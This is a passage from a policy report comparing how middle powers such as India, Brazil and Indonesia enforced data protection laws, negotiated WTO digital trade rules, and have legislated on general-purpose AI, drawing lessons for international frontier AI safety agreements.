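Each version gave people fewer rights against companies, or gave the government more freedom, than the one before. The rules on cross-border transfers loosened as the general localisation duty disappeared, but the government kept the power to bring it back. The Act (India Code, 2023) leaves stricter rules for particular sectors in place, including the central bank's order. The government may also exempt startups from several duties, and for the first five years it may exempt any company or class of companies from any provision. It appoints the members of the enforcement body, the Data Protection Board, for terms of only two years. The highest penalty is 2.5 billion rupees (under $30 million), whatever the size of the company.

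The implementing rules followed in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) notes that the largest data holders may have to store certain data locally if the government orders it. Most duties on companies start only in May 2027, according to law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' guide, *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*. That will be almost nine years after the Srikrishna committee's report.

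Even then, data protection rules need someone to enforce them. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board of India in May 2026, but by 14 November it had not finalised any appointment, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Meanwhile, *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) points out that courts have been sending litigants to the Board. A rule that took effect the same week in November lets companies that manage people's consent apply to the Board for registration, and Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Board is ready for them.

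Either the Indian state's priorities or its regulators' capacity could explain why it enforces some rules and neglects others. The central bank already had trained staff and could stop a payment company from growing, whereas the Board had to start from nothing. The two explanations lead to different advice. If capacity is the problem, a government that wants to apply frontier AI rules should give them to a regulator that already exists.

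### Indonesia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

Indonesia relaxed its data localisation rule in October 2019. Government Regulation 82 of 2012 had required operators of electronic systems for public services to keep a data centre in the country, and the authorities never made clear which private companies that included. Regulation 71 limited the duty mainly to public bodies and let private companies store data abroad as long as Indonesian authorities could still supervise them and get access. Even so, Global Solutions Initiative, using a 2021 study by Cory and Dascoli, ranks Indonesia with Russia and South Africa just behind China as the most data-restricted countries. The study found that the number of countries with localisation measures rose from 35 in 2017 to 62 in 2021, and the number of measures from 67 to 144.

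Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of October 2022 has many features of the GDPR, including rules for sensitive data and a test of whether a country receiving personal data protects it equally well. Fines can reach 2% of annual revenue. Companies had two years to prepare, but when the period ended in October 2024, the government had not yet set up the enforcement agency the law required. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* later listed Indonesia among the countries that had introduced such an agency.

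South Africa started earliest but was slower still. Its Protection of Personal Information Act of November 2013 drew on the EU's 1995 directive, but the government brought most of it into force only in July 2020 and then allowed another year for compliance. The first fine, of 5 million rand (about $270,000), came in July 2023 and went to the justice department, which had failed to renew its security software licences and then lost data in a cyberattack.

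The United Arab Emirates has several data protection regimes. The Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial free zones with their own courts and civil laws, adopted rules close to the GDPR in 2020 and 2021, and each has its own commissioner. A federal law has applied in the rest of the country since January 2022, but it exempts government bodies and government data. It also leaves the details to regulations, which the cabinet had not issued three years later.

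The free zones were set up to attract foreign business, yet they chose the stricter rules. International banks want rules that their European headquarters and customers will accept, so in this case the state competed for companies by copying the EU. A free zone for AI might do the same, but only if the companies it wanted to attract cared about safety rules as much as banks care about data rules.

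### Who refused the Osaka Track

All these laws govern what happens inside a country, whereas the Osaka Track was an attempt to write international rules on data flows and electronic commerce. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, launched it at the G20 summit in June 2019. Its principle was "data free flow with trust", which meant letting data cross borders while protecting privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The Japan Times (2019) reported that 24 countries signed a statement in support and that India, Indonesia and South Africa did not. The Week (2019) also lists Egypt, a guest at the summit, among those that did not sign. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed.

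India's official objection was that such talks belonged in the World Trade Organization. *India's policy on data must focus on access, not physical location*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the real obstacle was the government's attachment to data localisation. An official quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (2019) said Indonesia had not finished examining the requirements for electronic commerce, including the taxation of cross-border transactions. Kanth's *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (2019), citing participants, reports that all three countries refused to lend legitimacy to e-commerce negotiations that only some WTO members had joined.

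China's behaviour suggests that the forum did matter. China controls data exports more tightly than any of the three countries that refused to sign. Palit (2019) notes that it shared their reservations about data flows and wanted more discussion before the e-commerce talks covered the subject. Yet China had joined those talks, and it signed in Osaka. A government could therefore sign without giving up control of its data, so the three were not simply protecting their domestic rules when they refused.

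Whether a government had signed also had little to do with what it did afterwards. Indonesia loosened its localisation rule just over three months after refusing to sign. India dropped its general localisation duty from the 2023 law. Saudi Arabia, which had signed, passed a law in 2021 that banned most transfers of personal data abroad, then softened it in 2023 before it took effect. The G20 Research Group's *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Interim Compliance Report* scored how well members had kept a related promise to make their data frameworks work together. India and Indonesia received full marks, Brazil and Saudi Arabia got a partial score, and Türkiye and South Africa failed. The promise was vague and the scoring early, so these results are weak evidence for the same conclusion.

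### Testing the pattern

Four patterns plausibly summarize these cases, though only one fits every case: middle powers adopt the form of a foreign rule, keep the state's discretion, enforce late, and resist international rules on cross-border control.

All of them enforced late. The table compares the dates with the EU's own.

| | Law passed | Main duties enforceable | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
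| EU (GDPR) | April 2016 | May 2018 | 2018 |
| Brazil | August 2018 | August 2021 | July 2023 |
| India | August 2023 | May 2027 | Impossible until the Board has members |
| Indonesia | October 2022 | October 2024 | No agency when duties began |
| South Africa | November 2013 | July 2021 | July 2023 |
| UAE (federal law) | September 2021 | Tied to delayed regulations | Tied to delayed regulations |

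EU regulators issued their first fine about two years after their law passed, while Brazil took nearly five years and South Africa almost ten. Part of the difference is experience, since European countries had already worked under the 1995 directive for two decades. Brazil's TikTok fine shows that a late start need not lead to permanently weak enforcement. Someone judging Brazil in 2022, four years after its law passed, would have concluded, wrongly it now seems, that it had copied the GDPR for show.

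Most of the countries adopted the GDPR's form, but India is a partial exception. Its Act has similar consent requirements, breach notices and rights of correction, but omits several of the rights that make European law costly for companies. Greenleaf's count doesn't reflect such differences because it treats weak and strong laws the same. Any count of countries that have "adopted" frontier AI safety norms will have the same problem.

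The claim about state discretion fits India and the Emirates, but it fits Brazil and South Africa much less well, because the new regulators there began by acting against their own governments. Public bodies may have been easy targets, since they hold a lot of data, protect it badly and cannot threaten to leave the country. Even so, a regulator willing to fine the justice department has some independence. Brazil and South Africa are therefore better candidates for credible oversight of AI than one would expect from the wording of their laws alone.

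Resistance to cross-border data rules is narrower than it looks. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all loosened their restrictions on data transfers when it suited them, but India and Indonesia refused to promise other countries that they would, at least in a forum whose terms they had not set. For frontier AI, this suggests that a government's refusal to sign an international text is a poor predictor of its domestic policy. It also suggests that persuading these governments to accept foreign inspection of data centres, or limits written in Washington or Brussels, would be harder than persuading them to pass a similar law of their own.

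### Where data protection misleads

Data protection regulators have many domestic companies to oversee. Every bank, clinic and phone company in Brazil holds personal data, and the ANPD was able to gain experience with a telemarketing firm before it took on TikTok. A Brazilian frontier AI regulator would have no small local developers to start with, and would have to begin with some of the most valuable companies in the world. It would meet less resistance from local business, though. Indian startups won the possibility of an exemption from parts of India's privacy law, but no Indian startup is training a model large enough to fall under California's rules.

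Some people also notice when someone misuses their data. The ANPD reports that its enforcement division received 9,629 complaints and petitions between July 2023 and June 2025, nearly twenty times as many as in the previous period. But nobody in São Paulo would notice if a laboratory in California skipped a test for biological weapons capabilities, so nobody would complain. A regulator would have to hire or borrow testers to find the problem itself, and voters would have little reason to press it to do so until after a disaster.

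The EU also gives countries less reason to copy its AI rules than its data rules. A government that copies the GDPR closely enough can win easier access to European data for its companies, as Brazil did. The EU's AI Act offers no similar benefit to a country that copies its duties for frontier developers, and a country without such developers would have no companies to benefit from it. European AI rules may still spread, but with less help from trade.

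Data protection law also had more time to develop than AI law has had. The first European convention on data protection was 37 years old when Brazil passed the LGPD, and lawyers, courts and regulators in many countries had used its concepts for decades. By December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models had applied for only sixteen months. If middle powers took as long to enforce a frontier AI law as South Africa took to enforce its data law, a law passed in 2027 would produce its first fine around 2037. That delay would matter more than it did for privacy because time horizons in AI are much shorter, even if enforcement eventually became as serious as Brazil's.

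## What does middle powers' record in digital trade negotiations show?

Unlike a data protection law, a trade rule needs the consent of other countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and normally decides by consensus, so one member can block a text that all the others accept. Middle powers have recently done this on digital trade. In March 2026 Brazil and Türkiye refused a long extension of the 1998 ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and India has resisted adding a separate agreement on electronic commerce to WTO law. However, some governments have agreed in bilateral deals to terms they refused at the WTO.

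### The ban on customs duties and who gains from it

In May 1998 WTO ministers declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". Someone who downloads a film therefore owes no duty, though they might owe one if they imported it on a disc. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, traces the history of this moratorium for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. The moratorium was temporary, and ministers usually renewed it at their conferences, which take place about every two years. It was also soft law, meaning that no member could start a WTO dispute just because another had broken it. No member ever charged such duties, but Jose thinks this was more because they are hard to collect than because of the moratorium.

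Members never agreed on what counts as an electronic transmission. The United States includes both the signal and its content, so under its reading the moratorium covers a film sent electronically, while Indonesia includes only the signal. Indonesia is the only member that has created customs codes for certain intangible goods sent electronically, and it maintains that these codes are consistent with the moratorium.

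The ban benefits companies that export software, films and online services, as well as their customers. Governments of countries that are net importers of these products give up possible revenue, though estimates of how much vary widely. *WTO & E-commerce Moratorium* (Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee, 2026) cites a study by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that put the loss to developing countries at nearly $25 billion a year. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gives about $10 billion, of which India would lose more than $500 million. Supporters of the ban point to a joint study by the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, the WTO and UNCTAD. According to India Shipping News' *WTO extends e-commerce customs duty moratorium despite opposition from developing countries*, that study estimated the average effect at less than 0.33% of government revenue and suggested value-added tax as another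 way to raise the money.

These figures need not conflict, because $25 billion spread over more than a hundred countries can be a small share of their budgets. Governments may care more about policy space, meaning the freedom to choose a different economic policy later. *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, from the Indian think tank RIS, names India, South Africa and Indonesia as making this argument.

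India has more to lose than the others if duties return. Srishti and colleagues calculate that it was the world's fourth largest exporter of digitally delivered services in 2025, with sales of $328 billion, and that it has run a surplus in them every year since 2005. ThePrint's estimate of India's lost revenue equals about 0.15% of those exports. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because much of what India sells, such as software written to order for a foreign bank, might not be subject to customs duties. Even so, NASSCOM, the association of Indian technology companies, has always supported the moratorium.

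### How the moratorium lapsed in Yaoundé

As digital trade grew, WTO members began to bargain over renewing the moratorium on e-commerce tariffs. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal, and gave way only in the last days of the conference. The three opposed renewal again in Abu Dhabi two years later, according to White & Case's *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*. They gave way again. *WTO members agree to extend customs duty moratorium on e-commerce trade* (Rai, 2024) attributes India's concession to its good relations with the Emirati minister who chaired the conference. The 2022 decision had set an end date for the moratorium unless members agreed to extend it. The Abu Dhabi decision did not mention an extension, and stated that the moratorium would expire at the next conference or on 31 March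 2026, whichever came first.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026. The United States and a group of richer and poorer countries proposed a permanent moratorium that would cover content as well as signals. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states each proposed extending the old one until the next conference. Washington later offered to accept an extension to 31 December 2030. According to the American ambassador's statements to the WTO's governing council in May (Barloon, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*), it also offered to accept new language on aid for poorer countries and an equally long extension of a safeguard that stops members from bringing complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement about measures that break no rule.

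The moratorium expired because Brazil and Türkiye refused to extend it by more than two years and the United States refused to accept only two. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative blames the two countries by name. Barloon counted 164 members in favour of the American compromise and two against.

Kanth's (2026) *MC14*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of such deals, gives a rival account. It relies on anonymous delegates, many of whom blamed the United States for its "maximalist" agenda. They said Washington asked first for a permanent ban, then for ten years or more, and then for about four, while refusing to move on agriculture. Some delegates from small countries thought another two-year extension would have passed easily. Others admitted that they lacked the influence to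 object, which makes the count of 164 less impressive than it sounds.

The two accounts agree on the main facts. Either extension would have kept the ban in place, and each side preferred no ban to the other side's version. Brazil can fairly claim that it asked only for the usual term, but a government can end a rule by objecting only to how long it lasts.

According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), Brazil tied progress on electronic commerce to progress on agriculture, where it has clashed with the United States over subsidies and market access. Türkiye at first also wanted farm concessions in return for a longer ban. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that by May Türkiye was instead telling the governing council it had been unsure what counted as a transmission, and whether the ban covered internal taxes as well as customs duties. It then dropped its objection, leaving Brazil as the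 only country objecting. The council still had no agreement when it met in October (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

Reports conflict on whether India opposed a long extension. Outlook Business' *WTO Eyes Extension of Global E-Commerce Tariff Ban, India Pushes Back*, citing Bloomberg, reports that India still did as the conference was ending on 29 March. Official statements suggest otherwise. The American press release names only Brazil and Türkiye, and Barloon's 164 and two add up to the WTO's whole membership. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told reporters on 2 April that India had favoured "a little longer period" so that businesses could plan (The Week's *Extension WTO e-comm duty moratorium for longer period to give certainty* (2026)). In May India told the council that it would accept four years, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026). India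 had therefore dropped its opposition by the end of the conference, and the Bloomberg story probably describes its position before the final night.

The table sets out where the seven focus countries stood, by the American count and the published list of participants in the e-commerce agreement.

| | Among those threatening to block renewal in 2022 | Extension to the end of 2030 | On the e-commerce agreement's list, 28 March 2026 |
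|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Accepted | No |
| Brazil | Not named | Refused | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Did not block | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not named | Did not block | No |
| UAE | Not named | Did not block | Yes |
| Türkiye | Not named | Refused, then accepted in May | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Did not block | No |

None of the three countries that had threatened a veto in 2022 used one in 2026, so a prediction of the holdouts based on the earlier disputes would have been wrong.

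The breakdown also hurt governments that had not caused it. The safeguard against complaints about lawful measures lapsed with the moratorium, although India and several other developing countries wanted to keep it. Barloon told the council that the safeguard would not be revived.

### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

Some members had already stopped waiting for consensus. In December 2017, on the margins of an earlier conference, they announced talks on a fuller set of digital trade rules, which about 90 members eventually joined. The talks produced a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that accept it. India stayed out from the start, mainly because the talks took place outside the WTO's consensus procedure, according to Srishti and colleagues. India was also still writing its own rules on privacy and consumer protection, and feared that binding commitments would limit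 its choices. Brazil and the United States negotiated but did not endorse the text that 80 members agreed on in July 2024.

The WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce imposes mild obligations. Parties must recognise electronic signatures and contracts, act against online fraud and spam, and have some legal protection for personal data, which can consist of separate laws for particular sectors (WTO, *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, 2026). They may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content, but they may levy internal taxes, and they will review the ban in the fifth year. Developing countries can ask for up to five years to implement any provision, with a possible two more. The agreement does not require parties to let data flow freely across borders, and it does not ban them from demanding a company's source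 code. Parties may return to unfinished topics in later negotiations.

The agreement can become part of WTO law only if all members consent to adding it to the WTO's founding treaty. Its supporters asked for that consent in February 2025 and again in December, and failed both times. On 28 March 2026, in Yaoundé, 66 of them adopted interim arrangements to go ahead without it. The arrangements copy the WTO's procedure for settling disputes and add arbitration for appeals. The United Arab Emirates is the only focus country among the 66, which also include Kazakhstan, China and the EU. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint press release by Australia, Japan and Singapore, puts the participants' share of world trade at about 70%.

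The agreement enters into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so the EU and 18 of the other 39 participants would be enough. In June the organisers called mid-2027 an ambitious but feasible target, according to Kanth. In November, Switzerland, one of the participants, was still holding a public consultation that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*). The agreement is therefore unlikely to take effect before 2027.

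India then challenged the arrangement itself. In written questions for the council's July meeting, it asked what legal basis allowed the WTO's director-general to hold the acceptance documents, WTO staff to service the agreement, and a committee of its parties to report to the council. The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed her role and no WTO rule prevented it. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan shared India's concerns but had no problem with the agreement's substance. The US sided with India on the legal point and criticised Okonjo-Iweala again in October, when the EU defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026)).

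India's objection to procedure seems to be sincere, because it has applied it to a different agreement even though this left it isolated. At Yaoundé it alone kept a deal on investment facilitation out of WTO law, with 165 of the 166 members reportedly in favour (Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*). But India may also be open to a compromise. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that it might soften in exchange for a permanent right to subsidise its public food stocks. Goyal indicated in Yaoundé that clear legal safeguards could resolve the matter, according to *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026), and India has since circulated a paper proposing some. *How India Disrupts and Navigates the WTO*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, argues more broadly that India resists or embraces multilateral rules according to its trade interests.

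On 7 May the United States formed its own coalition with 18 other members, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Argentina, and they promised not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. The pledge took effect the next day for an unspecified period and is open to other members (Nation Thailand). Jose counted 23 participants by the end of the month. The pledge repeats a promise that most of the world had kept for 28 years, so it changes little for the companies it covers. John Denton, secretary general of the International Chamber of Commerce, called it a welcome sticking plaster.

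### What governments conceded in bilateral deals

Washington had already been securing the same promise from one government at a time. In a press release, the US trade representative claimed that by March 2026 the United States had commitments from dozens of countries, including nearly all its major trading partners.

Indonesia's case shows the contrast best. It had created the disputed customs codes and opposed renewing the WTO moratorium in 2022 and 2024. In July 2025, during talks over American tariffs, it promised in a joint statement with the White House to remove the codes, support a permanent moratorium, and recognise American data protection as adequate. A joint statement does not bind a government as a treaty does, and a later government could read it narrowly. But Indonesia did not block the moratorium at the decisive vote in Yaoundé.

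India made its own concessions outside the WTO. In its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, signed in July 2025, it accepted a limit on demanding source code from British companies. The e-commerce agreement that India refuses to join has no rule on source code. India did not promise Britain free data flows. It was still in talks with the United States in May 2026, and Kanth's sources believe that pressure from those talks explains why India changed its mind on the moratorium. India's large export surplus or lobbying by its technology companies would have been reason enough, but neither was new in 2026, so pressure explains the timing better.

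Malaysia, which is outside the focus group, went further in the agreement it signed with Washington in October 2025. It promised to align with American export controls and not to require American companies to hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, so the promise to align with them may do more for frontier AI governance than any text on electronic commerce, even though it was part of a tariff deal.

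Promises made in such deals may not last. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the new American agreements offer flexibility and quick gains but have limitations compared with WTO rules and traditional free trade agreements. A government that made a concession to avoid a tariff has less reason to keep its promise if the tariff ends or comes back anyway.

### Source code and the inspection of AI models

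Source-code clauses could directly affect AI safety. They bar governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The clauses are meant to stop governments from passing trade secrets to local competitors. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the ban to algorithms expressed in the code, but lets a regulator or court require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided it guards against disclosure.

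Such a clause would not block most frontier safety norms. A regulator does not need source code to require a published safety framework or an incident report, and testers can learn a good deal by questioning a model through the developer's ordinary service. After a serious accident, the exception for investigations would probably apply. Routine checks of code before release could conflict with the clause. If Indonesia required every developer to show its training code to a government laboratory before selling a model there, the clause might forbid it, because the demand would apply to every company in advance rather than arise from a specific case.

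It is less clear whether these clauses protect model weights, which result from training and are not written as instructions. A developer could argue that weights express an algorithm, while a regulator could answer that they are data. Trade agreements also usually contain national security exceptions, but a government would have to be willing to defend its use of one against the developer's home country.

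The clauses also affect countries unevenly. They limit what a government may demand of foreign companies, so they don't stop California or Beijing from inspecting developers at home. India, Brazil and Indonesia, which deal only with foreign frontier developers, would give up an inspection power that the developers' home countries keep. An Indian negotiator who concedes on source code to protect exports may not notice that this also limits what a future AI regulator can check.

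### Lessons for AI agreements

Brazil's farm demands suggest that a government may consent to an AI safety text in return for something that has little to do with safety, such as chips, cheaper access to models, or a concession on food subsidies. That could make agreement easier, since negotiators can trade with a government that wants something specific. Türkiye dropped its objection within six weeks without any visible farm concession, so a government may feel less strongly than its opening refusal suggests. But unrelated demands can also block a text that nearly everyone wants, as they did in Yaoundé, where negotiators ran out of time to agree on a trade.

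The defence of policy space suggests that an AI agreement should have clear definitions and a limited term. India and Türkiye both complained that nobody had defined what they were being asked to give up. An AI agreement would face the same complaint if it set duties for "frontier" models without a threshold or a procedure for changing it. Governments also found a fixed term easier to accept than a permanent one. The drawback, as Jose's history of the moratorium shows, is that every renewal gives each member another chance to demand something. A two-year ban on certain training runs might attract more signatures than a permanent one, but it could then expire because of an unrelated trade dispute.

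The biggest difference between digital trade and frontier AI is the position of the United States. In digital trade, it wanted rules on data and customs duties, and it used tariffs to press others to accept them. Indonesia, and probably India, changed position under that pressure. On frontier AI, Washington has avoided binding its own developers, so American pressure on a middle power would more likely be for lighter regulation. Bilateral talks that produced promises on data and customs duties could then produce promises not to regulate American models.

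Going ahead without the holdouts also worked better in digital trade than it might for AI. Two countries that agree not to tax each other's software both benefit, whatever Brazil does, and the e-commerce agreement can be useful to its members even though the United States has not joined. An AI safety agreement without the United States would leave out several of the companies whose conduct it was meant to change. The absence of India or Brazil would matter much less for now.

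Compliance is also easier to see in trade, because companies know when they have to pay a customs duty. The moratorium only required governments to refrain from something none of them was doing. A government that joined an AI agreement might have to pay for inspectors or open a data centre to foreigners, and it could not easily tell whether others were complying. The 66 members' acceptance of mild obligations in Yaoundé is therefore weak evidence that they would accept demanding ones.

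Finally, a breakdown in trade talks can be repaired. The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later restored it, the first time with retroactive effect. Companies lost some certainty but little else. If a ban on a dangerous kind of training lapsed for two years, a developer could train a model that way and release its weights before talks resumed, and renewing the ban would not undo the release.

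## What have middle powers put into law on general-purpose AI?

Most middle powers have kept their freedom to regulate general-purpose AI but have used little of it. They have published many guidelines, strategies and bills but adopted few binding rules, and almost none of those rules bind the companies that train the models. The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined what twenty jurisdictions had adopted or drafted by 30 July 2026 and found 382 relevant provisions. Of these, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of the 85.

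### How the researchers counted

The sample consists of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Peru and Kenya. It covers four of the seven focus countries (Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) but not Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye.

The study looked for rules in four areas: assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious incident, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Rules had to meet a minimum standard in each area to count. A duty to audit an AI system every year, for instance, did not count unless the text stated what the auditor should examine. For incidents, the study used the minimum threshold set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible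 disruption of critical infrastructure.

The dataset includes documents that define general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or that respond to risks specific to such models. Provisions on loss of control or on help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons always qualified. The 101 documents include statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills. For each provision, the researchers recorded the legal force of the document separately from the force of the wording. The distinction matters because most of the 94 provisions worded as a "must" are in documents that create no enforceable duty.

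They also recorded 205 confirmed absences of a rule. A researcher could record one only after searching the official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, and after an outside expert had seen the country report without pointing to anything missing. Ordinary trackers of AI law leave the same blank whether a country has no rule or nobody has checked.

The study captures what texts require, not what happens in practice, and the two can differ a lot. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The four areas and their thresholds come largely from EU, OECD and G7 documents, which partly explains why the EU looks most complete. The study leaves out defence and national security, where some of the rules on weapons risks may be. AI tools proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records. A researcher checked each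 against the original text, but the team relied on machine translation for Arabic. The study is a working paper, and the researchers picked its twenty jurisdictions for their range, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

### Much activity, few duties

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on assessing severe risks. But public authorities bear 46% of those duties, fewer than one provision in three applies before a model's release, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the results to a named authority. In most places, an assessment with alarming findings could therefore stay inside the organisation that wrote it.

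Testing rules are more numerous but no stronger. Of the 136 testing provisions, six are in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Most name a method, such as safety testing, but don't define what counts as failing. Only two provisions in the whole sample, one from the EU and one from the United Kingdom, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the main question in assessing biological weapons risk. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

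The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its results section counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a duty that applies to them. Under either reading, none of the focus countries in the sample has such a duty in force.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, none concerns offensive cyber capabilities, and none sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. More than half do not specify who should detect a breach. Rules on incident reporting are even less developed. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third binds Brazilian courts.

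The regulators' origins help explain this pattern. Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies with a role in AI oversight existed before they got that role. A central bank can instruct the banks it licenses, and an electoral court can instruct candidates, but neither has authority over an AI laboratory in San Francisco. The duties therefore fall on whoever the regulator already supervised. They can be effective, because a bank that ignores its supervisor risks its licence. But the older rules still determine which events must be reported. If a model taught someone to make a toxin without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, these regulators might receive no report.

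The table gives the results for the six emerging economies in the sample that matter most here.

| | Areas covered, of four | Binding provisions | Provisions on incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| India | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 2, both in a Dubai free zone | 0 |
| Kenya | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Brazil: binding rules for courts and campaigns, a stalled bill for developers

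Brazil has more binding law on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU. All of it comes from three instruments, one criminal, one judicial and one electoral. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to assess the AI they use, have the assessments audited, and report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, with corrective orders for failures. A 2026 resolution of the electoral court covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither resolution obliges a developer to assess, test or report anything. The total of 18 is somewhat uncertain because Schwab and colleagues treat the judicial resolution as hard law in their analysis but label it soft law in their bibliography.

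Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, would bind developers. By then, amendments were numbered up to 244, according to the Senado Federal's record, and senators voted without a formal count, according to Congresso em Foco. Vilela explains that the bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the highest, which includes systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. It also sets up a national system of AI regulators.

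Under the Brazilian Senate's text, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system would first have to assess its likely level of risk, including any systemic risk. If it found systemic risk, it would have to describe the model, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data before selling the system. Fines would have the same caps as under the country's data protection law. Two other provisions cover incident reporting by providers. The main one leaves the deadline to a regulator that has not yet set it, which makes the duty hard to breach.

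These duties resemble European ones, but they target a different danger. The bill defines systemic risk by significant harm to fundamental rights and sets no compute threshold. A developer could assess its model thoroughly for discrimination and invasions of privacy without testing whether it helps people make weapons. Some Brazilian lawyers object to regulating models at all. The IAB, an influential lawyers' institute, criticised a July 2024 draft as extremely complex and argued that the law should instead regulate how people use the technology.

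The bill has made little progress in the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for it in April 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). In June 2026 he postponed the vote because the deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report and the Chamber still needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026), and in late November the bill was still stalled. In a newspaper column, Leitão blames a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the large platforms (*Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, 2026).

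That group is probably only part of the explanation. It had also delayed a bill on competition in digital markets, but the Chamber passed that bill at the start of December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The competition bill had a finished report and the government's backing. The AI bill is also disputed because it would make developers pay the owners of works they train on (Caldero (2026), *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), so disagreement over copyright may be holding up its safety duties.

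Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect technology regulation to become extremely difficult in Brazil once a new Congress with a far-right majority takes office in February. Brazil might then settle for a narrower AI law. In June a committee of the Chamber approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, with duties on transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Such a law would protect a Brazilian refused a loan by an automated system, but it would give regulators little information about the underlying model.

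### India: voluntary by design

India's main text, the AI Governance Guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025, is not binding. The guidelines recommend that companies manage risks throughout an AI system's life, test whether people can keep control of it, and require human approval before it takes critical actions. They also commit the government to building institutions, including a national database of AI incidents to which companies would report without fear of punishment.

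Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction other than India that had deliberately separated reporting from penalties. A good argument for the separation is that companies that expect a fine have a reason not to report incidents, and a government with no frontier developer in its country badly needs information. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous incidents, because a developer in California gains little by reporting embarrassing facts to a regulator in Delhi, even without a penalty. India also has an AI safety institute, but it has no enforcement powers.

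India's one binding provision in the dataset comes from the February 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms. An intermediary must report AI-generated material to the authorities if it involves an offence that another law already requires people to report. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. Losing that protection would be serious for a platform, but the provision regulates AI-generated material rather than the models that produce it.

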